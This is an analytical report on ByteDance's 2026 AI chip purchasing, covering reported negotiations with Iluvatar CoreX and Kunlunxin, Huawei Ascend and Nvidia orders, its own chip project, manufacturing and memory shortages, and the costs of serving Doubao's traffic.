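Yicai's December 2026 headline that ByteDance trains AI models on Chinese chips refers to models released the year before. In Eastmoney's *字节Seed：未来国产算力可能会为大规模训练提供关键支撑* (2026), reprinted from Shanghai Securities News, Zhu Wenjia gives Seed-OSS as an early example of the Seed team's work with Chinese chips. Zhu is a senior member of the team who works on post-training, the stages after pre-training. ByteDance released the Seed-OSS models on 20 August 2025, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn* (2025), so pre-training must have finished before then.

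Zhu did not name the chip. It can't have been from Huawei's 950 series, because customers received the first samples of the 950PR in January 2026. It probably wasn't Iluvatar's either, since Iluvatar was not yet a major supplier in June 2026. It was most probably an older chip from Huawei or Cambricon, though ByteDance may have tested or rented chips from other companies. If it was Cambricon's, TMTPost's account of that company's role would look more plausible.

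Seed-OSS was a serious test. It is a dense model, so it uses all 36 billion of its parameters for every token, almost as many as the 37 billion DeepSeek-R1 uses. At 200 trillion useful operations a second per chip, the training run would have occupied 1,500 chips for 100 days. Completing it would have required working training kernels, stable links between many chips and a way to recover from faults.

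A flagship model needs much more. ByteDance doesn't disclose the size of its flagships, so the last two rows of the table are illustrations. One repeats the earlier example of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, trained on the 200 trillion tokens that leading foreign laboratories may use. It needs twice as many chips as in that example because the table assumes half the useful speed per chip. The other row assumes that the 5-trillion-parameter model under discussion would use 5% of its parameters for each token and train on 100 trillion tokens.

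| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Computing, relative to Seed-OSS | Chips needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS | 36 | 12 | 1 | 1,500 |
| DeepSeek-R1's size with leading laboratories' data | 37 | 200 | 17 | 26,000 |
| Possible 5-trillion-parameter model | 250 | 100 | 58 | 87,000 |

ByteDance's current flagships probably used less training data than the amount in the middle row, since Zhu said that the foreign laboratories use several times as much as Chinese companies do. Even with a quarter of the middle row's amount, the training run would be about four times as large as Seed-OSS's.

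A flagship model is larger than Seed-OSS, and if it is a mixture of experts, training it also involves sending tokens between chips at every layer, which training Seed-OSS did not test. A larger run has more faults, and each fault interrupts more chips.

Other Chinese developers were in a similar position in mid-2026. Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that companies widely used Chinese chips for inference, but that no developer was known to have pre-trained one of the country's top models on them. More developers were experimenting with Chinese chips at stages before inference, including post-training, which usually takes less computing than pre-training.

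Zhu's wording suggests that ByteDance had not gone much further by December. Zhu said that Chinese chips "may" provide crucial support for large-scale training in future, and that the experience with Seed-OSS would help with larger runs on the next generation. ByteDance would have little reason to be so cautious if it already trained its flagship models on Chinese chips, although it might prefer not to reveal the details. Yicai reports that Citic Securities expects Chinese chips to meet the training and inference needs of more large models in 2027. For training, that forecast depends on chips such as the 950DT, which had barely begun to ship when Citic made the forecast.

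## What did ByteDance negotiate with Iluvatar CoreX and Baidu?

ByteDance held talks with Iluvatar CoreX about buying at least 50,000 AI chips for delivery in 2026, probably worth between 0.6 and 1.5 billion yuan ($90 million to $220 million). The order could match a year's sales for Iluvatar but would take less than 1% of ByteDance's budget. Reports of ByteDance's interest in Baidu's Kunlunxin chips gave no quantity or price. By early December 2026, none of the companies had publicly confirmed either deal, and there were no reports that Iluvatar had delivered the chips or that the talks had failed.

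### Three accounts of the Iluvatar talks

Three news organisations reported on the purchase within four days, all relying on unnamed people.

| Account | Date | Stage | Number of chips | Kind of chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, in Business Recorder | 15 June | In talks, terms not final | At least 50,000 in 2026 | Most for inference |
| Lv and Chen, for Yicai | 18 June | In talks | 50,000 | Zhikai (inference) and Tiangai (training) |
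| Liu, for the South China Morning Post | 18 June | Already bought, at a favourable price | Tens of thousands | Not specified |

Reuters, the South China Morning Post and Yicai agree that ByteDance wanted tens of thousands of Iluvatar's chips. That claim may rest on very few people, because Reuters and the Post each relied on two sources, who could be the same two, and Yicai gave its figure of 50,000 after Reuters had published the same number. ByteDance and Iluvatar had not responded to Reuters or the Post when each published its report.

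The accounts of which kind of chip was discussed are closer than they seem. A TMTPost column from 22 June repeats Yicai's original Chinese wording, in which the talks were mainly about Zhikai chips. That is closer to Reuters' account than Yicai's English version, which gives the two series equal weight.

Sources disagree about how far the deal had progressed. Reuters' sources said on 15 June that the details could still change, while Liu's sources said on 18 June that ByteDance had "quietly bought" the chips. The two sides might have signed in between, but Lv and Chen still described talks on the 18th. ByteDance might also have bought a first batch before negotiating a larger one, but that is hard to reconcile with Reuters, whose sources said Iluvatar would become a major supplier only if a deal went through. Or Liu's sources may have called an informal agreement a purchase. It is safest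 to describe the deal as an advanced negotiation, possibly with some chips already on order.

Some Chinese coverage treated the purchase as more certain than that, although ByteDance had not announced it. DoNews' *5万GPU芯片大采购背后* (2026) describes it as an announced plan and suggests that the jump in Iluvatar's share price confirmed the news. The jump shows only that investors believed the reports.

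### What was the order worth?

The Chinese broker Huatai Securities estimated the average price of a Zhikai chip at 12,000 yuan, so 50,000 of them would cost 600 million yuan. Huatai also forecast that Iluvatar would earn 3.04 billion yuan in 2026 and ship just over 100,000 chips. That works out at about 30,000 yuan per chip, or 1.5 billion yuan for 50,000. The higher average includes the more expensive Tiangai chips, so it probably overstates the price of an order made up mostly of inference chips.

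The lower price, however, is probably out of date, although it fits Iluvatar's 2025 sales well. Lee's *700 million yuan paper profit underpins turnaround* reports that Zhikai chips brought in 339 million yuan that year, which at 12,000 yuan each means about 28,000 chips. The research firm IDC counted 45,000 Iluvatar chips shipped in 2025, according to DoNews, which leaves about 17,000 Tiangai chips at a plausible 35,000 yuan each.

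A price of 12,000 yuan per chip doesn't fit Huatai's 2026 forecast. If inference chips kept the 69% share of revenue they had in the first half of the year, they would bring in 2.1 billion yuan of the forecast revenue. At 12,000 yuan each, that would take 175,000 chips, but Huatai expected Iluvatar to ship only 100,000 chips in total. Even if all of those were from the Zhikai series, they would have to sell for about 21,000 yuan on average.

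Newer chips could explain a higher price. DoNews reports that Iluvatar released the second generation of Zhikai in late 2025 and planned to mass-produce the third in the second half of 2026. ByteDance would probably be buying one of these rather than the 2022 version that made up most earlier sales. About one billion yuan is a reasonable middle estimate for the order, or somewhat less if ByteDance got the favourable price that Liu's sources described.

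An order of 50,000 chips would exceed Iluvatar's total shipments in 2025 and be worth between 58% and 145% of its revenue that year. To meet Huatai's forecast, Iluvatar needed to earn about 2.1 billion yuan in the second half of 2026, and a one-billion-yuan order would supply nearly half of that. The forecast deserves some caution because Huatai's Hong Kong arm was one of four firms that Iluvatar hired to sell new shares in July.

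The order would take only 0.3% to 0.75% of ByteDance's 2026 budget for AI infrastructure, which TMTPost's *国产 AI 算力革命，走向「让子弹飞」时刻* puts at 200 billion yuan.

The 50,000 Zhikai chips would not carry much of Doubao's traffic either. If the June traffic needed 220,000 Nvidia H800s, as estimated earlier, the spring's growth in daily usage would have required roughly 6,000 more H800s every week. Even if a Zhikai chip did as much work as an H800, which is unlikely at this price, the order would cover only about eight weeks of growth. ByteDance would need far larger orders from other suppliers to keep up.

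### Iluvatar's growth and its first profit

Iluvatar CoreX was founded in 2015 and had 916 employees in June 2026. It relied on government projects early on, but says it has served more than 380 customers in fields including finance, healthcare and the internet. Dina (2026) reported in *Iluvatar CoreX seeks to raise $850m* that the company raised roughly $475 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January.

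Iluvatar CoreX's revenue nearly tripled to 945.7 million yuan in the first half of 2026, but it remained the lowest of the four listed Chinese GPU companies that Caixin Global (2026) compared. Moore Threads had revenue of 1.7 billion yuan, MetaX 1.3 billion and Biren 1.2 billion.

Iluvatar's accounts suggest that its growth came from inference chips, not from the computing clusters that Yicai's *China's GPU Sector Advances in First Half* (2026) credits. Sales of inference chips rose 7.5-fold to 654.2 million yuan, while revenue from complete systems, including clusters, fell by 68%.

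Iluvatar also reported its first half-year profit, of 106.3 million yuan, which came from investment gains rather than chips. It had paid 100 million yuan for shares in SJ Semiconductor, a chip-packaging company that listed in Shanghai, and by the end of June those shares were worth 856 million yuan. Without its investment gains, Iluvatar would have lost about 654 million yuan.

The company also reports an adjusted profit of 246 million yuan, which excludes share-based pay and listing costs but includes the investment gains. Without those gains, Iluvatar would have had an adjusted loss of about 514 million yuan, compared with 300 million a year earlier. It spent 559 million yuan on research, more than three times its gross profit.

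Fast growth also used up Iluvatar's cash. Its operations used 2.8 billion yuan in six months, and customers owed it 1.24 billion yuan at the end of June, more than its revenue for those six months. In July it sold 14.9 million new shares at HK$476 each, 15% below the last closing price, and raised about HK$7 billion ($896 million) after costs.

Lee reports that Iluvatar planned to spend about 60% of this money on materials and components, because memory and some other parts were scarce. That is about 3.6 billion yuan, several times the value of the ByteDance order. Iluvatar was therefore preparing for much more growth than one customer would bring, or for a long shortage of parts.

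### Is there a large new customer in the accounts?

Iluvatar CoreX published its interim results on 28 August without naming any customers or saying how many chips it had shipped. It attributed its growth partly to closer cooperation with "key customers" and listed the internet first among the industries where it has deployed chips at scale. Both descriptions would fit ByteDance, but also other companies.

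Iluvatar's inference chips brought in about 252 million yuan in the second half of 2025 and 654 million in the following six months. At 12,000 to 21,000 yuan each, the later figure represents 31,000 to 55,000 chips. ByteDance could therefore have received tens of thousands before July, as a literal reading of Liu's report would allow, but that would have been a large share, perhaps most, of the inference chips Iluvatar sold in that period.

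The profit margins make that less likely. Iluvatar's gross margin on inference chips rose from 32% to 36% in a year, helped by the higher price of the improved Zhikai chip. Selling most of these chips to one customer at a favourable price should have lowered the margin, and a 10% discount on all of them would have cut it to 28%. The improvement could have hidden a modest discount, or ByteDance's chips might have been due for delivery later in the year.

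At the end of June, Iluvatar also held only 54 million yuan in advance payments from customers, down from 127 million in December. A 10% deposit on a one-billion-yuan order would have been 100 million yuan, so ByteDance had not paid a deposit of that size by then, at least not directly. ByteDance could still have placed an order, since a large customer may be able to pay after delivery or buy through a company that builds the servers.

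Iluvatar sold server components for 14.8 million yuan that had cost it about 186 million, and said it accepted the loss to support long-term strategic relationships. Its total Hong Kong revenue exactly matched the proceeds from this sale, so the buyers were probably there.

If those buyers also bought chips, the cheap components worked as a hidden discount. The loss of 171 million yuan equals 26% of Iluvatar's inference-chip revenue. Because a discount in this form would not have lowered the margin on the chips themselves, it could explain how a customer got a favourable price while the margin rose. But the accounts don't connect these sales to ByteDance, and buyers other than large Chinese companies might also purchase through Hong Kong.

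Iluvatar's inventories also rose, from 710 million yuan to almost 2 billion in six months. That increase was large enough to cover a one-billion-yuan order, since the chips for one would cost about 640 million yuan to make at the company's first-half margin. But the company had good reason to stock up even without such an order, because parts were short.

The interim results don't identify the manufacturer of Iluvatar's chips either. DoNews describes Iluvatar as the first Chinese company to mass-produce chips of this kind with a 7-nanometre process, but does not name the factory. Iluvatar's 0.27% stake in SJ Semiconductor is weak evidence of who makes the chips, because SJ mainly packages chips made by other factories and Iluvatar presents the stake as an investment. Without knowing the manufacturer, outsiders can't easily judge whether Iluvatar could more than double its shipments in a year.

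### Kunlunxin's customers and listing plans

Kunlunxin is larger than Iluvatar and has more experience with big internet companies. TMTPost, citing IDC, puts Kunlunxin's 2025 shipments at about 116,000 chips, level with Cambricon's and more than twice Iluvatar's. Baidu began developing AI hardware in 2011 to reduce the cost of running its search engine, and turned the chip business into a separate company in 2021. At first Kunlunxin got more than 90% of its revenue from Baidu, but by the end of 2025 other customers provided over half.

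Besides Tencent, those customers include the online retailer Pinduoduo, according to TMTPost. In 2025, Kunlunxin also won part of a large purchase by the state-owned phone company China Mobile and built a cluster of 32,000 of its own chips. An order of 50,000 chips would therefore be a much smaller step for Kunlunxin than for Iluvatar.

Kunlunxin was preparing to sell shares at the time of the reports. It had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in January 2026, and TMTPost reports that it began preparing for a second listing in Shanghai in May. In late June, the technology news site The Information reported that Kunlunxin was aiming for a valuation of $50 billion in Hong Kong, a price nobody had yet paid. That was about 16 times its valuation in a funding round a year earlier, and more than Baidu's entire market value at the time, which was roughly $36 billion.

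The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026), which gives the value in Singapore dollars, relays from the same report that Kunlunxin had set an unusual condition for investors, asking them to buy chips worth three to seven times as much as the shares they wanted. Reuters could not immediately verify this.

If the report is right, some of Kunlunxin's new orders may reflect demand for its shares more than for its chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin is targeting a $50 billion Hong Kong IPO*, notes that share sales in Hong Kong raised nearly $44 billion in the first half of the year, so investors might well have accepted such terms. There is no sign that ByteDance was among those investors.

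### Would ByteDance buy from a rival?

ByteDance had practical reasons to consider Kunlunxin. Kunlunxin's chips already ran at scale in Baidu's own services, and it could probably supply more of them than Iluvatar could. If Iluvatar knew that ByteDance was considering Kunlunxin, it also had more reason to lower its price, even if ByteDance never ordered from Kunlunxin.

The main objection to buying from Kunlunxin is that part of ByteDance's payment would go to Baidu, a rival. Kunlunxin's engineers would probably also need to know which models ByteDance runs and how much traffic it expects, since they would have to tune their software for those models. And if chips ran short, Baidu might want to supply its own services first.

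Tencent competes with Baidu in the same markets, so its purchases suggest that these problems need not prevent a deal. A stock-market listing could also help by giving Kunlunxin outside shareholders who want it to sell to everyone, though it would help less if Baidu kept control. ByteDance could limit the risk by running only routine work on Kunlunxin chips and keeping its newest models on other hardware. It would face fewer of these problems with Iluvatar, which does not run a rival chatbot.

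### What happened after June?

According to TMTPost's July article, ByteDance quickly denied that it was considering Kunlunxin chips. But the article quotes no statement, and it dates the original report to late June, although Reuters had published it on June 15. ByteDance may have denied a later version of the story, or the article may be wrong. Both the second-hand denial and the original report are weak evidence, since the report said only that ByteDance was considering the chips.

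Later coverage added little to the first reports of the Iluvatar order. On 25 June, Chen (2026) still called it a "reported plan" in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*. On 8 July, Dina described the companies as in talks, and in August Lee wrote about what would happen if a deal materialised. DoNews and TMTPost both mentioned reports, without naming a source, that Alibaba was also talking to Iluvatar.

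In its August results, Iluvatar listed important events since the end of June. The list covers the July share sale and a plan to issue free shares to existing shareholders, but no sales contract. By November the company was promoting a newer chip, the Tiangai 300. DIGITIMES's *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests* (2026) covers Iluvatar's own test results for it.

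The silence doesn't show that the deal failed, because ByteDance rarely reveals what it buys and Iluvatar may have agreed not to name it. But the people behind the June reports may have had reasons to exaggerate, since anyone close to Iluvatar or Kunlunxin stood to gain if investors expected an order from ByteDance. Iluvatar's shares rose 12% after the Reuters story, less than four weeks before the company sold new shares, and Kunlunxin was about to approach investors.

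Iluvatar's annual report for 2026 should provide better evidence. Companies listed in Hong Kong normally publish the share of sales that went to their largest customer. If Iluvatar sold directly to ByteDance and delivered 50,000 chips during the year, one customer should account for roughly a fifth to a half of its revenue.

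## What else did ByteDance buy in 2026, and could it get and afford enough?

The Iluvatar order was a small part of ByteDance's buying programme. The company planned to spend more than 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, and discussed raising its capital spending to as much as $70 billion. Its profits could cover the lower figure and most of the higher one. Getting enough chips was harder, because Chinese factories couldn't make enough of them, Nvidia's H200 had not reached China by the end of April, and ByteDance's own inference chip performed worse than the company had hoped.

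### A budget that kept growing

The Financial Times reported the first figure for ByteDance's planned 2026 spending in December 2025. The Standard's summary of that report put the preliminary plan at 160 billion yuan and gave a figure of 85 billion yuan for "the AI CPU", which almost certainly means AI chips in general. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), ByteDance might spend more on chips if governments eased the restrictions on Nvidia, and would probably lease more data centres abroad as a backup.

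Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, citing two sources, that the plan had grown to more than 200 billion yuan by 9 May. One source attributed the increase to ByteDance's growing commitment to AI and the rising price of memory chips. Because memory prices are rising, a 25% larger budget doesn't necessarily buy 25% more computing. For example, if memory made up 20% of the cost of a server and its price doubled, the server would cost 20% more, and the larger budget would buy only about 4% more servers.

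Less than three weeks later, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) described talks about spending up to $70 billion that year. Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026* gives Bloomberg's range as 400 to 500 billion yuan and puts ByteDance's 2025 spending at around $25 billion.

The apparent doubling of the budget in three weeks probably comes from comparing figures that cover different things. The 160 and 200 billion yuan were for AI infrastructure, while Bloomberg's figures seem to cover all of ByteDance's capital spending. Bloomberg's $25 billion for 2025 is about 170 billion yuan, more than the 160 billion that ByteDance had planned for 2026, and a company expanding this fast would hardly have planned a cut.

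The latest figure, from September, is the same $70 billion. *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026) said ByteDance was still considering it, but the article relied on earlier media reports, so it is weak evidence that the figure was still current.

All the 2026 figures are plans or discussions, and only the $25 billion for 2025 is money already spent. ByteDance is privately owned and hasn't published its capital spending for the year.

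ByteDance would also have struggled to spend $70 billion mainly on Chinese chips. Huawei expected revenue of about $12 billion from all its AI chips in 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Wu's *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*. Buying Huawei's entire output would have taken only about a sixth of the $70 billion. Most of the money would have had to go on buildings, power supply, networks and memory, or on American chips for data centres abroad.

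### Planned, ordered or delivered?

The table shows how far each purchase had progressed, according to reports published by early December 2026. Most of the quantities come from unnamed sources.

| Purchase | Reported size | Furthest stage reported |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend chips, all models | Over 40 billion yuan in 2026 | Planned; ByteDance buys from Huawei, but the amount delivered is unknown |
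| Huawei Ascend 950PR | A share of hundreds of thousands of chips for three companies | Ordered |
| Cambricon chips | No figure | Regular supplier; amount delivered unknown |
| Nvidia H200 for use in China | 20,000 chips, about $400 million | Planned; none in China by the end of April |
| Nvidia chips in data centres abroad | Billions of dollars in leases | In use |
| Qualcomm custom chips | Millions | A deal in May, "in talks" in June |
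| ByteDance's own inference chip | At least 100,000 in 2026 | Design finished, performance below expectations |
| ByteDance's own CPU | No figure | Early version in use |

### Huawei and the rush of April 2026

The 40-billion-yuan figure dates from 2025, when TechNode relayed a report from the Chinese site Icsmart. ByteDance had bought almost no Ascend chips that year but expected the first batch soon, as part of an initial order worth tens of billions of yuan. Icsmart attributed the change to the end of Nvidia H20 deliveries in April 2025 and to rapid growth in token use at Volcano Engine and in the Doubao app.

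Interest then moved to the 950PR. In April, shortly before DeepSeek released its V4 model, The Information's *DeepSeek's New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei* reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had placed bulk orders totalling hundreds of thousands of the chips. Its five sources said the price had risen 20% in recent weeks.

After DeepSeek released V4, the three companies approached Huawei about new orders, as did firms that rent out computing power, according to Reuters' *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch* (2026). DeepSeek had adapted V4 to run on Huawei's chips, and the cloud companies wanted to sell access to the model. Its larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte per parameter, one copy takes up 800 GB, the memory of seven 950PRs.

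ByteDance therefore had a reason to buy these chips besides the growth of its own models. Some of the 950PRs it ordered in April were probably meant to run DeepSeek's model for Volcano Engine's customers. No source gives the number, and the same chips could later run Doubao.

If ByteDance ordered a third of a total between 200,000 and 600,000 chips, it would have received about 70,000 to 200,000. At 60,000 yuan each (Reuters' lower price plus the 20% rise), they would have cost 4 to 12 billion yuan. Reuters reported its prices at about the time of the increase, so they may already include it. If they do, the order would have cost less.

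### Is 40 billion yuan plausible?

Reuters reported a price of 50,000 to 70,000 yuan for a 950PR, so 40 billion yuan would buy 571,000 to 800,000 chips. That is 76% to 107% of the about 750,000 that Huawei planned to ship in 2026. Alibaba and Tencent were also buying in bulk, so the 40 billion yuan can't all have been for 950PR chips.

Huawei's expected AI chip revenue leads to a similar answer. The expected $12 billion is about 80 billion yuan, or some 54,000 yuan for each of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make. That average fits the reported prices well. ByteDance's 40 billion yuan would be half of this revenue, which seems too much for a single customer when *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Huawei was also Tencent's largest Chinese supplier.

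The sum becomes much more plausible if it covers complete systems. A chip needs a server, a network, power equipment and cooling, which can cost far more than the chip. China Telecom recently invited bids for 5,248 AI servers and supporting equipment, with a maximum price of 25.8 billion yuan, or 4.9 million yuan per server, according to 第一财经. If each server held eight chips at the 950PR's price, the chips would account for about a tenth of that maximum. At the same rate, 40 billion yuan would buy about 8,100 servers with a total of 65,000 chips.

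This is only an illustration, because 第一财经 doesn't name the chip or say how many each server contains, and winning bids may be much lower than the maximum. But it shows that the same 40 billion yuan could buy from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand chips.

The timing suggests that the plan also included older chips. A batch that was about to arrive in 2025 was too early to be the 950PR, so it must have been an earlier model, probably the unpopular 910C. The first delivery may also have been smaller or later than TechNode suggested.

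A budget of 40 billion yuan for several generations of Huawei systems is believable. But ByteDance may not have received systems worth that much in 2026, because the 950PR reached full production only in the second half of the year and demand exceeded supply.

### Cambricon and Nvidia

No public source gives the size of ByteDance's orders from Cambricon. In December Reuters' sources called both Cambricon and Huawei long-standing suppliers and expected ByteDance to keep buying from them. But ByteDance bought almost nothing from Huawei in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with that description unless it bought Ascend chips in earlier years or rented them.

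Cambricon's output sets a rough limit on how many chips ByteDance could buy from it. Cambricon shipped about 116,000 chips to all its customers in 2025, according to IDC figures cited by TMTPost. If it doubled its output in 2026 and sold half to ByteDance, ByteDance would get only about 116,000 chips.

ByteDance's plans for Nvidia chips changed more. In December 2025 it expected to buy 20,000 H200s at about $20,000 each if both governments allowed the sale. That would have cost about 2.7 billion yuan, or 3% of the chip budget. Two months later, Mo, Potkin and Pan (2026) reported in *ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say* that ByteDance planned to spend over 160 billion yuan, more than half of it on Nvidia chips and its own chip.

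More than half means at least 80 billion yuan, nearly all of the 85 billion that ByteDance had set aside for chips in December. That would have left almost no money for 40 billion yuan of Huawei chips. The simplest explanation is that ByteDance planned both for being able to buy Nvidia chips freely and for being unable to. Feng reported in May that ByteDance had since given Chinese chips a larger share of the budget, which fits this explanation.

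ByteDance did not receive the H200s in the spring, and accounts differ on what Beijing had approved. In March Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had recently approved the chip (*Huaweis new AI chip find favour with ByteDance Alibaba*, published in The Standard). At the end of April, Nvidia had still shipped none to China because the US and Chinese governments disagreed about the conditions of sale. On 9 May Feng wrote that Beijing had not yet allowed companies to import the chip.

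ByteDance could use better Nvidia chips abroad by renting them. The Standard reports that the company was spending billions of dollars on leases for overseas data centres, where it trained models and served foreign customers. The B200s in Malaysia that Huxiu described were part of this approach. Companies often treat rent as an operating expense, so ByteDance's capital budget may leave out much of this spending. A new American rule put such rentals at risk in November, but that was too late to affect most of the year's supply.

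### Qualcomm and ByteDance's own chips

Four reports from May and June 2026 about Qualcomm, an American company best known for smartphone processors, are hard to reconcile. On 26 May Bloomberg reported a deal between Qualcomm and ByteDance for millions of application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for one kind of work. Qualcomm would prepare ByteDance's completed design for manufacture. Reuters could not confirm the report (Singh, *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with TikTok owner ByteDance, Bloomberg News reports*).

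A month later, *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the two companies were only discussing a custom design. The next day, *Qualcomm plans China-specific data center chips* (James, 2026) described a separate range, Dragonfly, that would include AI chips weak enough to meet American export limits.

*ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance was working with Qualcomm to speed up its next central processing unit (CPU) and help secure factory capacity. A CPU is the general-purpose processor that runs ordinary software in a server. Agents need CPUs as well as AI chips because a CPU usually runs the tools a model calls, such as a test program or a web browser.

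Some of the reports could describe different parts of one relationship. Bloomberg's "millions" can't refer to powerful AI chips delivered in 2026, because that would be more than Huawei's whole Ascend output. The chips may be smaller, or the number may cover several years. If the design was complete in May, they also can't be the new CPU, which ByteDance aimed to finish by early 2027 and mass-produce in the second half of that year. An early version of the CPU has run in ByteDance's data centres since late 2025.

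ByteDance began building a team for its inference chip in 2019. In 2024, Reuters reported that the company was working with the American designer Broadcom on an AI processor that Taiwan's TSMC would manufacture. By February 2026 ByteDance was negotiating with Samsung instead. Mo and colleagues' sources expected samples by the end of March and at least 100,000 chips during the year, rising later to as many as 350,000. ByteDance called the information inaccurate but didn't say which part.

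Later reporting supports the existence of the project but not its schedule. The chip reached tape-out in 2026, meaning engineers sent the finished design to a factory for a first production run, but its performance disappointed the company, according to a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost summarised in TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026). The team had modelled the chip on Google's Tensor Processing Units and was working on a successor when its head, Shi Yunfeng, resigned in November.

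ByteDance probably wouldn't make 100,000 of its first chip if it were weak, though it could still use some for undemanding work. Its own chips therefore probably handled little of Doubao's traffic in 2026. Still, Reuters' sources said in December that ByteDance planned to spend more on them.

### Why suppliers could not make enough

The main limit inside China was chip manufacturing. The most advanced factories print the finest patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet machines, which Chinese companies can't buy because of export controls. Chinese factories have to print such patterns in several passes with older machines. Each pass takes time and can introduce errors, so a factory gets fewer working chips from the same equipment. Reuters reported that output of the Ascend 950 would fall short of demand because of the controls on chipmaking tools. It also reported in December that SMIC,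 China's leading contract chipmaker, had faced limits on expanding.

Foreign factories could only partly solve the supply problem. In the autumn, TSMC suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and steered them towards its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are more than a decade old. Samsung also came under tighter American rules. These limits came late in the year, but they threaten ByteDance's access to both of the foreign manufacturers it had considered for its own chip.

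Memory was the second limit. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the world's HBM, and American rules restrict its sale to China. Data-centre construction worldwide has also made ordinary memory scarce and expensive. ByteDance's talks with Samsung covered memory as well as manufacturing, and one source told Mo and colleagues that this made the deal particularly attractive. Huawei's standard 950PR avoids part of the problem by using ordinary memory, but this makes decode slower.

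A finished chip also needs a packaging substrate, a multilayered board that connects the contacts on the silicon to the larger ones on a server's circuit board. Large AI chips need large substrates with many layers, which are difficult to make without defects. Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, the Chinese chip designer Hygon, ByteDance and several packaging companies were competing for the supply, according to *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (Wang, 2026).

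Wang also relays a report that ByteDance was preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on substrates by 2030. That looks far too high for substrates alone, since it exceeds ByteDance's original 2026 budget for all AI chips. If a substrate made up 5% of the price of a 60,000-yuan chip, it would cost 3,000 yuan, and 100 billion yuan would buy 33 million substrates, about 22 times the number of Ascend chips Epoch AI expected in 2026. The figure may include the chips mounted on the substrates, or the press may have reported an official target without its context. The report is better evidence that ByteDance expects a long shortage than of how much it will spend.

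The scarcest part limits how many chips can be finished. If SMIC made twice as many chips but substrate makers supplied no more boards, ByteDance would receive no more finished chips. Paying more can move a buyer up the queue, as the 20% price rise for the 950PR suggests, but it can't quickly increase the total supply.

### Did users notice the shortage?

The evidence of a chip shortage at ByteDance is indirect. The company restricted early access to Seedance 2.0 and shifted computing from consumer to business products, which would both make sense if it were short of chips. But companies also limit access to new models while they test them, and ByteDance may have shifted computing because business customers pay more.

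The higher price of Doubao 2.1 Pro doesn't prove a shortage either, since customers were paying for a more capable model and could still buy cheaper ones. DeepSeek linked its pricing to hardware more openly, saying that the price of V4-Pro could fall significantly once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems shipped in large numbers. This implies that scarce hardware was keeping the price up.

A chatbot can also be short of chips without making users queue. At busy times, ByteDance could process requests in larger batches or switch some users to a smaller model. Users would then get slower or weaker answers and might not know why.

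### What the traffic earns and costs

凤凰网科技 reported that the app's income was less than one million yuan a day, which can't have included much from subscriptions. 高 and 陈 put the app's computing costs at tens of millions of yuan a day in May, so its income covered only a small fraction of them.

Volcano Engine earns far more from models if it comes anywhere near its rumoured 2026 target of 15 billion yuan. 李 reported that Doubao Work, the office assistant, passed two billion yuan in annual recurring revenue from businesses within three months.

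No one outside ByteDance knows what it costs to serve all 180 trillion tokens a day. The earlier estimate for June was that this would take 330,000 H800-class chips, including enough for busy hours. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour, the price DeepSeek assumed in its 2025 figures, would cost about $15.8 million a day. The table compares this with other amounts, converted at 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

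| Item | Million yuan a day |
|---|---|
| The app's income, first half of 2026 | Under 1 |
| Doubao Work's recurring revenue from businesses, November | About 5.5 |
| The app's computing, May | 20 to 90 |
| Volcano Engine's income from models, if it meets the target | About 41 |
| Computing for all Doubao tokens, June | About 106 |
| ByteDance's net profit, first half of 2026 | About 740 |

The two computing estimates are hard to reconcile. The app probably uses 5% to 20% of the tokens, but in the table it accounts for 19% to 85% of the cost. Chat can cost more per token than agent work because the model reuses less of the input it has already processed. 高 and 陈 also worked partly from list prices, which may overstate what ByteDance pays for its own computing. The lower end of their range is therefore more plausible.

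If outside customers use about a tenth of the tokens, serving them would cost about 11 million yuan a day, roughly a quarter of what Volcano Engine hoped to earn from models. The comparison is less exact for video, which brings in a large share of the revenue and probably needs more computing per token. Even so, paying customers seem to comfortably cover the cost of serving them. Most of the total cost comes from ByteDance's own use, including free chat in the app, programming by its staff and any work its models do for Douyin. Some of that use may pay for itself through advertising or saved labour, but it brings in no income that outsiders can link to the models.

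ByteDance most clearly loses money on free chat. With 200 million daily users, the app's computing costs 0.10 to 0.45 yuan per user per day, while each user brings in less than 0.005 yuan. Paid plans could narrow the gap. At an illustrative price of 50 yuan a month, ByteDance would need 12 to 54 million subscribers to cover the computing costs, or 3% to 13% of the app's monthly users in September. The real number would be higher, since people who pay for a chatbot tend to use it more.

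### Could ByteDance afford it?

ByteDance's net profit fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. Revenue rose by about 30% to $120 billion, helped by TikTok's advertising and shopping business abroad, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026).

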